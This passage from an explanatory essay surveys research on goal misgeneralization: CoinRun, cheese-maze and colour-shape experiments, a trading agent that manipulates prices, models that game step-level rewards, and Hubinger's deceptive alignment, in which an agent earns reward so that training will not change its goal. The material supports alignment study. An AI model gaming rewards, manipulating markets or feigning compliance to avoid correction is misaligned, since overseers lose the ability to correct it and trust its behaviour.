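The trained agent also gained 0.0005 on average in 1,000 test runs when the market's random price movements were moderate. Under the same conditions, a conventional method that was given the form of the market model but estimated its parameters from 500 simulated orders lost 0.256 on average. The agent's profit was statistically indistinguishable from zero when the movements were as large as those the researchers estimated from Microsoft's shares.

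The test used the same simulated market as the training, so there was no shift, and the agent earned high reward by manipulating the price. This would be reward misspecification for a firm that wanted only lawful profits, but it was a success for Tsaknaki and colleagues, who wanted to know whether an agent could find such a strategy. The reward printed in their paper is S·v − κv², where S is the price, v is the amount bought and κ is the 0.0003 above, so it rewards the agent for buying even though buying costs money. They note that this explains why the agent buys first, and that it sells first when the sign is reversed. Either order can make a profit in this market.

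A few other studies come closer to the penny-stock trader. In *Factor Representation and Decision Making in Stock Markets Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained one agent during the 2008 financial crisis and another during the rising market of early 2006, then let each trade in the following period without further training. They describe the first agent's strategy as risk-averse and the second's as risk-seeking. *Once Burned, Twice Shy?* (2023) uses a similar design with simulated traders, all rewarded for profit, some trained with market bubbles and some without. But an agent still pursuing profit would also be cautious if it predicted another crash. To show a proxy goal, researchers would have to find an agent that kept avoiding risk even when doing so clearly cost money.

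Language models can also trade at a loss simply because they are following instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez Lira put them in a simulated stock market and found that they followed their instructions even when this lost them money, and did not try to make money unless told to. Their goal came from the prompt rather than from something that had accompanied reward in training.

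### Whether the label is arbitrary

Any behaviour maximises some reward R′. For example, if the reward is 1 for doing exactly what the agent did and 0 for anything else, every agent is a perfect optimiser, and so is a stone lying still. Calling any one such R′ the agent's goal can therefore look arbitrary.

Some of these alternatives are harmless. Doubling every reward gives a new R′ but leaves the best actions unchanged, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that such changes don't affect their measure of goal-directedness. Others are harder to dismiss. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so that a mouse wandering at random does as well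 at reaching it as any mouse could. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero for any goal that a system cannot affect, which seems right for the black hole, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting a goal depends on how one models the situation.

The best answer to the objection is that attributing a goal to an agent is justified when the goal predicts what the agent does in new cases. A reward for "exactly what it did" predicts nothing about a situation the agent has not yet met, whereas "close to a dollar" does. If the dollar-seeker faces 20 new choices, each among three shares, someone who knows its goal can predict all 20 correctly, which random guessing would achieve about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

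New cases can also distinguish one proxy goal from another. To test whether their CoinRun agent had learned to go right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether someone who knows how an agent was trained can predict its behaviour in unfamiliar environments. It uses agents from more than 100 training procedures and tests each in over 250 such environments.

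The question about the cheese matters much less as a result. If the goals "this piece" and "any cheese" would lead the mouse to act the same way in every situation it will ever face, the choice between them makes no practical difference. Otherwise, someone can offer the mouse a different piece and see what it does.

But designers often want to predict what an agent will do in situations that they have not been able to test. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that past behaviour may not settle this even when everyone knows the agent's goal. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and wants as many patients as possible to do well. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works for the patients it has seen. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure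 at a certain level. Two different sets of beliefs about how blood pressure affects the treatments fit everything the AI has seen. Working through the equations gives these success rates:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen so far, under either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, under one set | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the other | 80% | 40% |

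An AI with the first set of beliefs gives treatment 1 to patients on the second drug, and an AI with the other set gives them treatment 0. Neither AI's record shows which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues also derive exactly when the record does rule out a choice. Roughly, ruling one out is easier when the new condition was already common in training. A trader's record may rule out very little in a market unlike any it has seen, and an observer who doesn't know the trader's goal has even less information.

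Inferring goals is even harder with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people can interpret an animal's behaviour because they already roughly know its drives, such as feeding and fleeing. With a language model they know neither the drives nor the beliefs, and many combinations of the two predict the same behaviour. Methods that infer goals from behaviour must also assume something about how well the agent acts. Classic versions assume that it acts optimally and later ones allow for random errors, but Arghal and colleagues doubt that such assumptions hold for agents built on language models.

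## Experiments in which game-playing agents pursued the wrong goal

The first experiments to demonstrate proxy goals in trained agents began as a project by five researchers who met through AI Safety Camp, a research programme. They trained agents to play simple video games, then changed one feature of each game. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) reported in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the agents played as skilfully as before but no longer pursued what had earned them reward. They called this an objective robustness failure. The 2022 version of the paper, with Langosco as first author, adopted the term goal misgeneralization, which Rohin Shah of DeepMind had proposed.

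All the games came from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games in which a program generates varied levels, so an agent can't succeed just by memorising a sequence of moves. Koch and colleagues trained most of their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and the agents saw only the pixels on the screen.

### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on that version, then tested it on new levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent still dodged obstacles and enemies and ran to the right-hand end. It sometimes bumped into the coin on the way, but it often missed it and kept going.

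Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and almost 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many. Their agent also ran to the end. When they made the coin invisible, the agent earned almost the same reward as when it was visible, so it must have been collecting coins by accident. Without a control like this, a low score could mean that the agent had become worse at playing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a later study of how to prevent such failures, checks for this by calculating what its agents would have earned if the proxy had been the reward.

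The agent's training did not distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end, so it may seem unfair to call its goal wrong. A person who had played only the standard game, without being told the rules, might also have run past the coin. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that this ambiguity is the problem. In a more realistic task, designers may not notice until the agent is in use that its training did not distinguish between two goals.

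Koch and colleagues trained more agents, putting the coin in a random place 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the time, and tested them all with the coin always in a random place. The more often the coin was moved in training, the less often the agent ran past it in the test. An agent trained with the coin moved 2% of the time ran past it about a third as often as one trained with the coin never moved. Agents trained with the coin moved more often also died or got stuck more often, perhaps because finding a coin is harder than running right.

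When 2% of coins are displaced, or 2,000 levels out of 100,000, an agent that always runs right and misses every displaced coin still collects 98% of the available reward. The penny-stock trader with mixed goals also lost very little reward in training. The CoinRun result suggests that training can correct losses this small if they recur often enough.

Shah and colleagues moved the coin in most training levels, but only within the last 20% of the level. At test time, the resulting agent found coins anywhere in the level, including near the start, where no training coin had been. It was enough that running to the end was a noticeably worse strategy in training than looking for the coin, even though the training levels didn't include every position.

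### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agent contained two different proxies. Koch and colleagues trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization, a more elaborate relative of REINFORCE in which the network has two outputs. One is the policy, and the other, called the critic, estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation. During training, if an action leads to more reward than the critic's estimate, the update makes that action more likely. After training, the critic has no influence on what the agent does.

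In the 2022 version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by comparing its estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the wall at the level's end at least as much as the coin.

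The agent ran through the passable wall all 114 times it got there, and kept moving right. The critic's estimate of reward was highest just before the agent reached the wall, where the coin usually stood in training, and lower after it had gone through. If the policy had learned the same proxy as the critic, the agent would have stopped at the wall or turned back.

The agent was therefore rewarded for collecting coins, while its critic assigned high value to the wall and its policy was to move right. Langosco and colleagues call the policy's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that such a mismatch could produce a wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation. The mismatch also means that someone who inspected the critic to identify the agent's goal would have predicted the wrong one.

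A weakness of the experiment is that neither output was trained on what to do beyond the wall. Touching the coin ended the level, so the agent had never had to decide whether to stay at the end. It could have run through the wall more from a leftover habit of pressing right than from a preference for being further right. But the habit and the preference are hard to tell apart for most of the level, since the agent steered around obstacles and then continued right.

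### Cheese in the corner

Koch and colleagues built a second test of a positional proxy, based on an idea from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A mouse had to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and throughout training the cheese was in the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the top right corner. As in CoinRun, the agent could have identified its target by sight, but it learned to go to a location instead.

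The researchers trained 15 networks in all to control the mouse, enlarging the region where the cheese could appear from the single corner square for the first to a 15-by-15 block of squares for the last. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later analyzed these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They found that the two trained on the smallest regions didn't go after cheese outside the top right 5-by-5 block, while the others sometimes did.

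Mini and colleagues focused on the network trained with cheese anywhere in the 5-by-5 block. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept those with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. They also discarded mazes with cheese in the familiar block, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the rest, it usually headed for the corner, but in some it went to neither place.

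Mini and colleagues could partly predict which way the mouse would go. They fitted a logistic regression model to three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese measured both in steps and in a straight line. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was longer. The model predicted the mouse's choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The distance from the cheese to the corner was the most useful of the three. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

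Roughly, the mouse heads toward the top-right corner and turns aside for cheese that is close, especially if the cheese is near that corner. All the cheese it had eaten in training was near there. Cheese in the bottom left seems to attract the mouse less, perhaps because that cheese is less like the cheese that earned reward in training.

Mini and colleagues also looked for where the network, which has 3.5 million parameters, represents the cheese's location. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 small grids of numbers, called channels, each a coarse map of the screen. Eleven of the channels had high values wherever the cheese was. To test whether the mouse used them, the researchers replaced the values in those channels with values from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second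 maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

They could even steer the mouse by changing a single number. When they raised one of the 32,768 values at that stage of the network, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the square of the maze that corresponded to that value. This worked less well for squares far from the route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself was more effective than any of their edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

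A further edit subtracted the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the network's activity. This greatly reduced the mouse's tendency to go to the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Another edit made the mouse more likely to go to the top right corner, and applying both edits together produced both effects. The tendencies to seek the cheese and the corner therefore seem to be at least partly separate inside the network. However, adding the cheese difference did not make the mouse more likely to seek the cheese, and reversing the second edit did not make it less likely to go to the corner.

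### Whether the mouse has a goal

These results make it hard to say what the mouse's goal is. The usual summary of the experiment, "It wants to reach the corner," is a poor description of the mouse that Mini and colleagues studied, though it seems right for a mouse whose training cheese was always in the corner. Even in mazes that forced a choice, the intended goal predicted the outcome 71.4% of the time, so the corner can have predicted it at most 28.6% of the time.

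Two fixed desires, one for cheese and one for the corner, do not seem to fully explain the mouse's choices, even if each target is worth less the longer it takes to reach. A mouse with those desires would resemble the penny-stock trader, which valued both profit and one-dollar prices, but it would care only about the number of steps to each target. The best predictor of the actual mouse's choice was the distance between the cheese and the corner. Mini and colleagues also found some effect of the straight-line distance to the cheese, measured through the walls, even after accounting for steps, although they are less confident of this effect than of the others.

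More complicated goals might fit the mouse's choices better. A mouse that valued every moment spent near the corner, and treated cheese as a bonus, would detour more readily for cheese near the corner than for cheese far from it. With enough adjustments, one could probably write a single goal that fits every choice, but it would be little more than a list of the mouse's habits and might predict little about its behavior in new mazes.

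Mini and colleagues prefer to say that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. This is compatible with Shah and colleagues' definition, under which an agent has a goal only relative to a setting, so the same network can have one goal in some mazes and another elsewhere. If goals depend on context, a designer needs to know which situations bring out a proxy goal, as well as whether the agent has one.

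### Yellow gems and red lines

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the agents learned to go to a place or in a direction when they should have learned to look for an object. In another maze experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to go to a yellow gem. The gem's position was random from the start, so the agent had to find it by its appearance. Then they replaced the gem with two objects, a yellow star and a red gem. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it always went to the yellow star.

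In the 2022 version, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line, then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 tests. If the designers had wanted it to collect lines, it had learned the wrong goal, but the training reward had not distinguished colour from shape. The simplest interpretation is that the agent pursues colour rather than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this summary is partly wrong. They first noticed that the comparison was uneven, because the game shrinks its picture before the agent sees it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The two yellows were also slightly different shades. They built a simpler maze without these faults, and training in it took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, which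 let them train more than 1,000 agents.

The first 100 agents were trained identically except for the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and the levels it is trained on. All learned to find a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most had a strong preference for the gem, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. But when the line was green instead of red, many chose the line and others still chose the yellow gem, so neither a preference for yellow nor a preference for lines describes the whole group.

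The explanation lies in how the agents see. A screen image reaches the network as three separate pictures, one each for red, green and blue light, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | In the red picture | In the green picture |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | A line | A line |
| Yellow gem | A gem | A gem |
| Red line | A line | Nothing |
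| Green line | Nothing | A line |

An agent can find the yellow line using only one of these pictures. Suppose it has learned to use the green one and does so in both tests. It can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and seems to prefer colour. A green line looks exactly like the training target, so the agent picks the line over the gem and seems to prefer shape.

To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green one. The agents divided about evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. Preference between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in preference between the gem and the red line, so other factors may also have mattered. One agent preferred the green line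 to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it probably responded to shape as well as colour.

The proxy here is a feature the designers had no reason to think about, since people do not see red and green as separate pictures. The trader that looked for the number 1 on its screen, whatever the currency, had the same kind of goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* has since extended such tests with a colour and two shapes that appear only after training.

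Retraining also produced some very unusual agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, which appears in all three pictures. Exactly one was highly capable yet strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when choosing between two lines that each appeared in only one of the pictures. A researcher who had trained ten agents would probably have seen neither. Every experiment here that describes one trained agent therefore warrants caution, because repeating the training might have produced a different goal.

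### Following the wrong partner

Unlike the others, the experiment in which an agent followed its partner between coloured spheres was not built to produce a proxy goal. A DeepMind team had trained the agent to learn from others in its surroundings, and Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe its failure as one they did not design.

At the start of each episode, the program picked a new random order for the five spheres. The agent could discover the order by trial and error, incurring many penalties, or copy it from its partner. The partner sometimes vanished partway through an episode, so the agent also had to remember the order and carry on alone. It learned to do this, and typically visited the spheres in the correct order on its first try.

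For the test, Shah and colleagues kept the partner present throughout and ran the agent 100 times each with an expert, a partner that moved at random, and the "anti-expert" that led it into repeated penalties. With the anti-expert, an agent less skilled at following would have done better, because it would have lost track of the partner and collected fewer penalties.

The proxy here is another agent's behaviour. This is more troubling than a fixed corner of a maze, because whoever controls that other agent also controls where the trained agent goes.

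Two details make the case less clear-cut than it looks. The designers wanted the agent to imitate its partner and set up the training to encourage this, but they did not want it to do so when imitation visibly lowered its reward. The training also included an extra objective, unrelated to reward, of predicting the partner's position relative to the agent's own. No reward depended on following the partner, but this objective trained the network directly to keep track of it, which may have made following easier to learn.

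### Keys and chests

In the last of Koch and colleagues' games, the agent pursued keys, which it needed to earn reward. The game, based on an idea from the researcher Matthew Barnett, takes place in a maze containing keys and locked chests. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

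Suppose a training level has four keys and eight chests. Every key the agent finds lets it open another chest and earn one reward. A test level might have eight keys and four chests. The agent then needs only four keys, and the rest are worthless.

Koch and colleagues found that, on the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. They describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Its reward was much lower on the test levels than on the training levels.

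Gathering spare keys is weak evidence for that goal if the agent opens every chest in the end. The training method discounts reward by 0.1% for each step of delay, so a 50-step detour before the last chest reduces the value of that chest by only about 5%. An agent that wanted to open chests but was careless about time might behave the same way. A rarer behaviour is stronger evidence. The game shows pictures of the keys the agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them, even though it had a usable key and a chest was still locked. It may have mistaken the pictures for keys in the maze, but an agent that wanted to open chests would have had no use for them either way.

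### Small networks and hand-picked changes

The agents in these experiments are tiny by current standards. The cheese-maze network has 3.5 million parameters, while Gopher, a language model that DeepMind had already built by 2021, has 280 billion, or 80,000 times as many. Each agent also learned a single game from scratch. The mouse's training included nothing about what cheese is or why anyone would want it, whereas an agent built on a language model starts with a great deal of information about what people usually mean by a task. That information might help it learn the intended goal or might give it more proxies to learn instead, and the maze experiments can't show which.

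Ramanauskas and Şimşek expect larger models to show similar failures, because other researchers have found that retraining a language model with a new seed can change its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They retrained their mice hundreds of times to look for outliers, and they point out that nobody could afford to do the same with a leading model.

The experimenters also chose what to change after training, and they picked a feature they knew had never varied during it. Even the spheres agent, whose training nobody had designed to go wrong, failed because someone introduced an anti-expert. The experiments prove that training on a correct reward can produce a competent agent with the wrong goal, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own examples, many of which they designed to fail. To estimate the frequency, they propose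 listing the features that stay fixed throughout an agent's training, varying them afterwards, and counting how many of the changes reveal a wrong goal.

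## When a means to reward becomes the goal

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent needed a key to open a chest, so keys were a means to reward, unlike the wall at the end of a CoinRun level, which only stood beside the coin. An agent has to take some interest in means to get far. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), illustrates the difference between means and ends with a chess player who cares about protecting the queen only insofar as it helps to win. A player who would protect the queen even at the cost of the game has turned a means into an end.

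### Two cleaning robots

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can pursue a proxy and still earn high reward in training. In side-effect alignment, pursuing the proxy causes the result the designers reward. In instrumental alignment, the agent pursues the rewarded result because that gets it more of the proxy. "Alignment" here means only that the agent looks well behaved during training. The paper illustrates both with a cleaning robot, which we can suppose is rewarded for clean floors.

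One robot wants to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It has no interest in clean floors, but it earns a high reward because sweeping cleans them. This makes it side-effect aligned. If it later finds that it can scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will do so in order to sweep again.

The other robot's goal is to get as much dust as possible inside its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to vacuum the floor, so cleaning serves that goal. This robot is instrumentally aligned, and it stops cleaning when it finds a better source of dust, such as the soil in a potted plant.

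Training may fail to correct a proxy of this kind even when the timing of the reward shows that it is for something else. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for lamp light. The only way to turn on the lamp is to press a button, and the light comes on ten seconds later. The reward also arrives ten seconds after each press, so it must come from the lamp. But an agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants light both press as often as they can, so they earn the same reward.

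### Classifying the one-dollar price

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more general case, where a third factor increases both the proxy and the rewarded result. The penny-stock trader fits this description best. A higher final price increases the profit and, as long as the price is below a dollar, brings it closer to a dollar. Closeness to a dollar does not itself produce profit, and a small trader's profit does not move the price. If we describe the proxy more loosely, as a share's rise to a dollar, then the trader is side-effect aligned, because the rise makes the sale profitable.

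A large trader could instead be instrumentally aligned. If it can push prices toward a dollar by trading in bulk, it needs money to do so, and profit becomes a means to one-dollar prices. Such a trader might make ordinary, profitable trades even in the hundred-dollar market, and its account would look excellent until it had saved enough to push prices toward a dollar.

### A small credit for being halfway there

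An agent that values a means even slightly for its own sake can do very badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) demonstrates this in an environment with only three states. At each step, the agent chooses to move or to stay.

| State | If the agent moves | If it stays | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Reaches the middle with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains | 0 | 0 |
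| Middle | Goes to the end | Remains | −1 | M/20 |
| End | Returns to the start | Returns to the start | M | M |

People want the agent to reach the end as often as possible, and the true reward reflects this. The middle is an unpleasant but necessary step on the way. The learned reward is an estimate of the true one, and its only error is that it gives the agent some credit for being in the middle.

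Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1%, so the credit is 5. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps at the start on average, then one in the middle and one at the end. Each round takes 102 steps and earns 99 in true reward, or 105 in learned reward. The averages per step are:

| Behaviour | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Reach the middle and stay there | 5 | −1 |
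| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore goes to the middle and stays there. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average in this environment. The end reward is 20 times the credit, but the agent can collect it only about once in 102 steps, while it can collect the credit at every step. Any credit above 0.99 would keep the agent in the middle.

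These figures are averages over an unlimited future, and a short-sighted agent would behave better. If the agent discounts reward by 10% for each step of delay, staying in the middle is worth 50 to it and always moving is worth about 102, so it goes on to the end. At a 1% discount, staying is worth 500 and moving about 203, so it stays. The more patient agent earns less true reward because it gives more weight to the small credits still to come.

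### The general theorem

Crediting the middle is reasonable in this example, because the end is one step away. Marklund and colleagues measure how good a state is by its value, V*, which is how much more reward than the long-run average an agent can expect from that state onward if it acts optimally. With M at 100 and ε at 1%, the middle's value is 97.1 higher than the start's, and the end's is 99.0 higher. The middle is therefore almost as valuable as the end, although its own reward is −1.

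A learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value if it is a mixture of the two:

r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V*

Here r is the true reward and β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. The definition also permits multiplying r̂ by a positive number or adding a constant, since neither changes which behaviour is best. In the example, a β of about 6% produces the credit of 5, and a β of just over 2% is enough to make the agent stay in the middle.

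The theorem covers any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If the learned reward contains at least that much, M is large enough and ε is small enough, then every policy that maximises the learned reward earns a true reward of −1 per step. The proof works whenever ε is below a third of the minimum β and M is above 9 divided by the square of that minimum. These conditions are stricter than necessary. For a minimum β of 6%, they require M to exceed 2,500, although the calculation above shows that 100 is plenty when ε is 1%.

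The theorem applies only to the three-state environment, and the result depends on how long the agent has to wait there. If it always left the start immediately, a round would take three steps and earn 35 per step in learned reward, so the credit of 5 would not be enough to make it stay. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble in more complex environments where the agent cannot often return to the states with high reward but can often visit some state with a high value but a reward well below average. They have not proved this, and they think their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

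### How a learned reward comes to credit means

Designers sometimes deliberately reward a means to the goal, because an agent learns faster if it gets some reward along the way. The boat in CoastRunners got points for hitting targets on the route, and the AI that ran a business got credit for its bank balance. Marklund and colleagues are more concerned with rewards that a program learns from people's choices.

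In the usual method, people watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. A program then fits a reward function to their choices, on the assumption that people judge only the rewards within each clip. But people also consider where a clip leads. In Van Roy's example, a robot has to find a treasure, and neither clip is long enough for it to get there. Under the method's assumption, a person would be indifferent between the clips, but a real person would probably prefer the one in which the robot gets closer. The fitted function then treats getting closer as rewarding in itself.

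Marklund and colleagues prove that this can turn the learned reward entirely into value, with a β of 1. Their proof assumes that data is unlimited and that people's choices reflect the rewards in a clip plus the value of its last state. It also assumes that people compare single steps that begin in the same state, and that these comparisons together link all the states. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

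Something like this happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the game using a learned reward, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point out that the agent could return to the top rung any number of times, whereas finishing the level ended the game.

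Language models can do much the same when a second model scores each step of their reasoning. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained models on mathematics problems and found that adding up the step scores led the models to write preparatory thinking without solving the problem. In one response, the first three steps set out an approach and the next six attempted the solution, with mistakes. Summing the scores made the opening steps more likely and the faulty ones less likely, so the model could improve its score by leaving out the solution. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by counting only the lowest score among the current and later steps, which a model can't raise by adding more good steps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that repeat early steps known to earn partial credit, and subtracts 0.3 from the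 reward of a model that keeps repeating steps without reaching the answer.

### From the reward to the agent

All these are cases of reward misspecification, whereas the penny-stock trader's proxy goal formed inside the agent.

The arithmetic of the three states still applies to an agent like the trader. If it values the middle at 5, the end at 100 and the start at 0, it will stay in the middle, wherever those values came from. But the explanation of how the middle got its credit doesn't apply, because it depends on how people compare clips. Training on the true reward would also discourage this mistake, since each extra step in the middle would reduce the agent's reward by 1.

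A small change to the environment removes that correction. Suppose that during training the middle always sends the agent on to the end after one step, so the agent's only decision is whether to leave the start. An agent that wants the true reward leaves, and so does an agent that also values the middle at 5. Both earn 0.97 per step, so training can't distinguish them even though the reward is correct. If staying in the middle later becomes possible, the first agent still moves on but the second stays, which is an example of goal misgeneralization.

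The large trader that pushes a share up to a dollar and never sells makes a similar mistake, since the rise was a means to a profitable sale. It fails differently with hundred-dollar shares, because a move toward a dollar usually means a loss. But in the three-state environment, the middle state is still the only way to reach the end, so an agent can fail by valuing a means too much even when the means works as well as before.

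### Would an agent that understood its means drop them?

One might expect a capable agent to give up a means once it stops working. Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know it's gone. Likewise, the trader that used rising prices to find profits stopped buying those shares when the exchange announced its fee.

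This works if the agent still has the original goal, knows that the means no longer serves it, and uses that knowledge when it acts. The trader that wanted one-dollar prices for their own sake did not have the original goal, so the announcement did not change its behavior.

Animals can fail the third condition. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Some spent two days on the final stage of training and others seven. Before a test, the researchers let the mice drink one of the flavours freely. The briefly trained mice pressed much less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other one, while the longer-trained mice pressed about equally after either. In another test, the drink arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and each press restarted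 the wait. The longer-trained mice pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks.

When Manusky and colleagues suppressed activity in a brain region involved in habits, the longer-trained mice became sensitive to the outcome again. This suggests that the mice could still take the outcome into account but that habit had kept them from doing so. It does not show that they wanted to press the lever for its own sake. The effect may be weaker in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments that failed to produce such habits through repetition.

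A stronger version of the objection, according to *Subgoal Stomp*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would prevent a means from replacing its goal, because changing its goals would make its present ones less likely to be achieved. But this assumes that the agent already has the intended goal and some control over how training changes it. An agent that learned the proxy first would have the same reason to protect the proxy.

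The objection is stronger when training is varied. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that an agent with a patchwork of narrow proxies will do worse each time it meets a new kind of training task, so training will strengthen motives that work across many tasks. For example, an agent that collected keys regardless of need would lose reward whenever spare keys were useless. However, the broad motive that replaces the proxies may be a desire for reward itself, which the designers did not intend either. The essay also describes it as highly plausible that training will offer too few kinds of incentive to rule out a patchwork.

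Better understanding makes an instrumentally aligned agent behave worse, because the agent drops the behaviour its designers wanted once it finds a better means to its goal. The robot that collects dust stops cleaning floors as soon as it understands that potted plants are a better source. Hubinger and colleagues describe an extreme form of instrumental alignment, which they call deceptive alignment, in which the agent does what earns reward so that training won't change its goal.

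In one example, an agent goes through five episodes in a small grid. The designers reward it for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training can change the agent only after each of the first two episodes. If it goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three. To choose the second strategy, the agent has to care about later episodes, know that training would change it, and expect training to end. A simple maze-running agent probably meets none of these conditions.

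## Why training settles on one goal among many that fit

If two goals lead to the same action in every training situation, they earn the same reward, so reward cannot explain why an agent learns one and not the other. Researchers have suggested that the outcome depends on how simple a goal is, how easily the agent can detect what the goal refers to, what the network represents before training, and how early and how often training rewards the goal. These explanations overlap, but they don't all predict the same goal for the penny-stock trader.

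### What reward leaves open

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem formally by comparing the reward U that the designers use with an alternative reward Ũ. A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between U and Ũ if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. Ũ substantially diverges from U if, under some possible distribution, every policy that maximises Ũ does very badly on U.

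The simplest version of the penny-stock example meets both definitions. Let U be the profit and Ũ the closeness of the final price to $1. When the agent chooses between shares A, B and C, buying A is the only optimal policy for either reward. When it chooses between X, Y and Z, the best policy for Ũ is to buy Y, which loses $500 even though a profit of $120 was available.

Friedl and colleagues then prove a lemma about training methods that may produce any agent that acts optimally for U throughout training. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, such a method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal. One example is an agent that acts optimally for Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, it also acts optimally for U in training, so the method may produce it. But the rewards diverge, so it does very badly on U somewhere else, while still acting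 competently because its actions are the best ones for Ũ.

The proof is short because its assumptions are strong. It requires the goals to agree on the best trade in every training choice, so it doesn't apply if they differ on even one, such as the choice between the 95-cent share and the 40-cent share. Real training maximises average reward only approximately, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that such training can still produce a proxy goal.

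The more important assumption is that the method may produce any optimal agent. Friedl and colleagues define "may" by what the developers know, so the lemma describes what developers can't rule out, not how likely it is. If the developers knew that their method favours profit over closeness to a dollar, the lemma would not apply to them. How much developers should worry therefore depends on what real training methods favour.

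### Steering without seeing the reward

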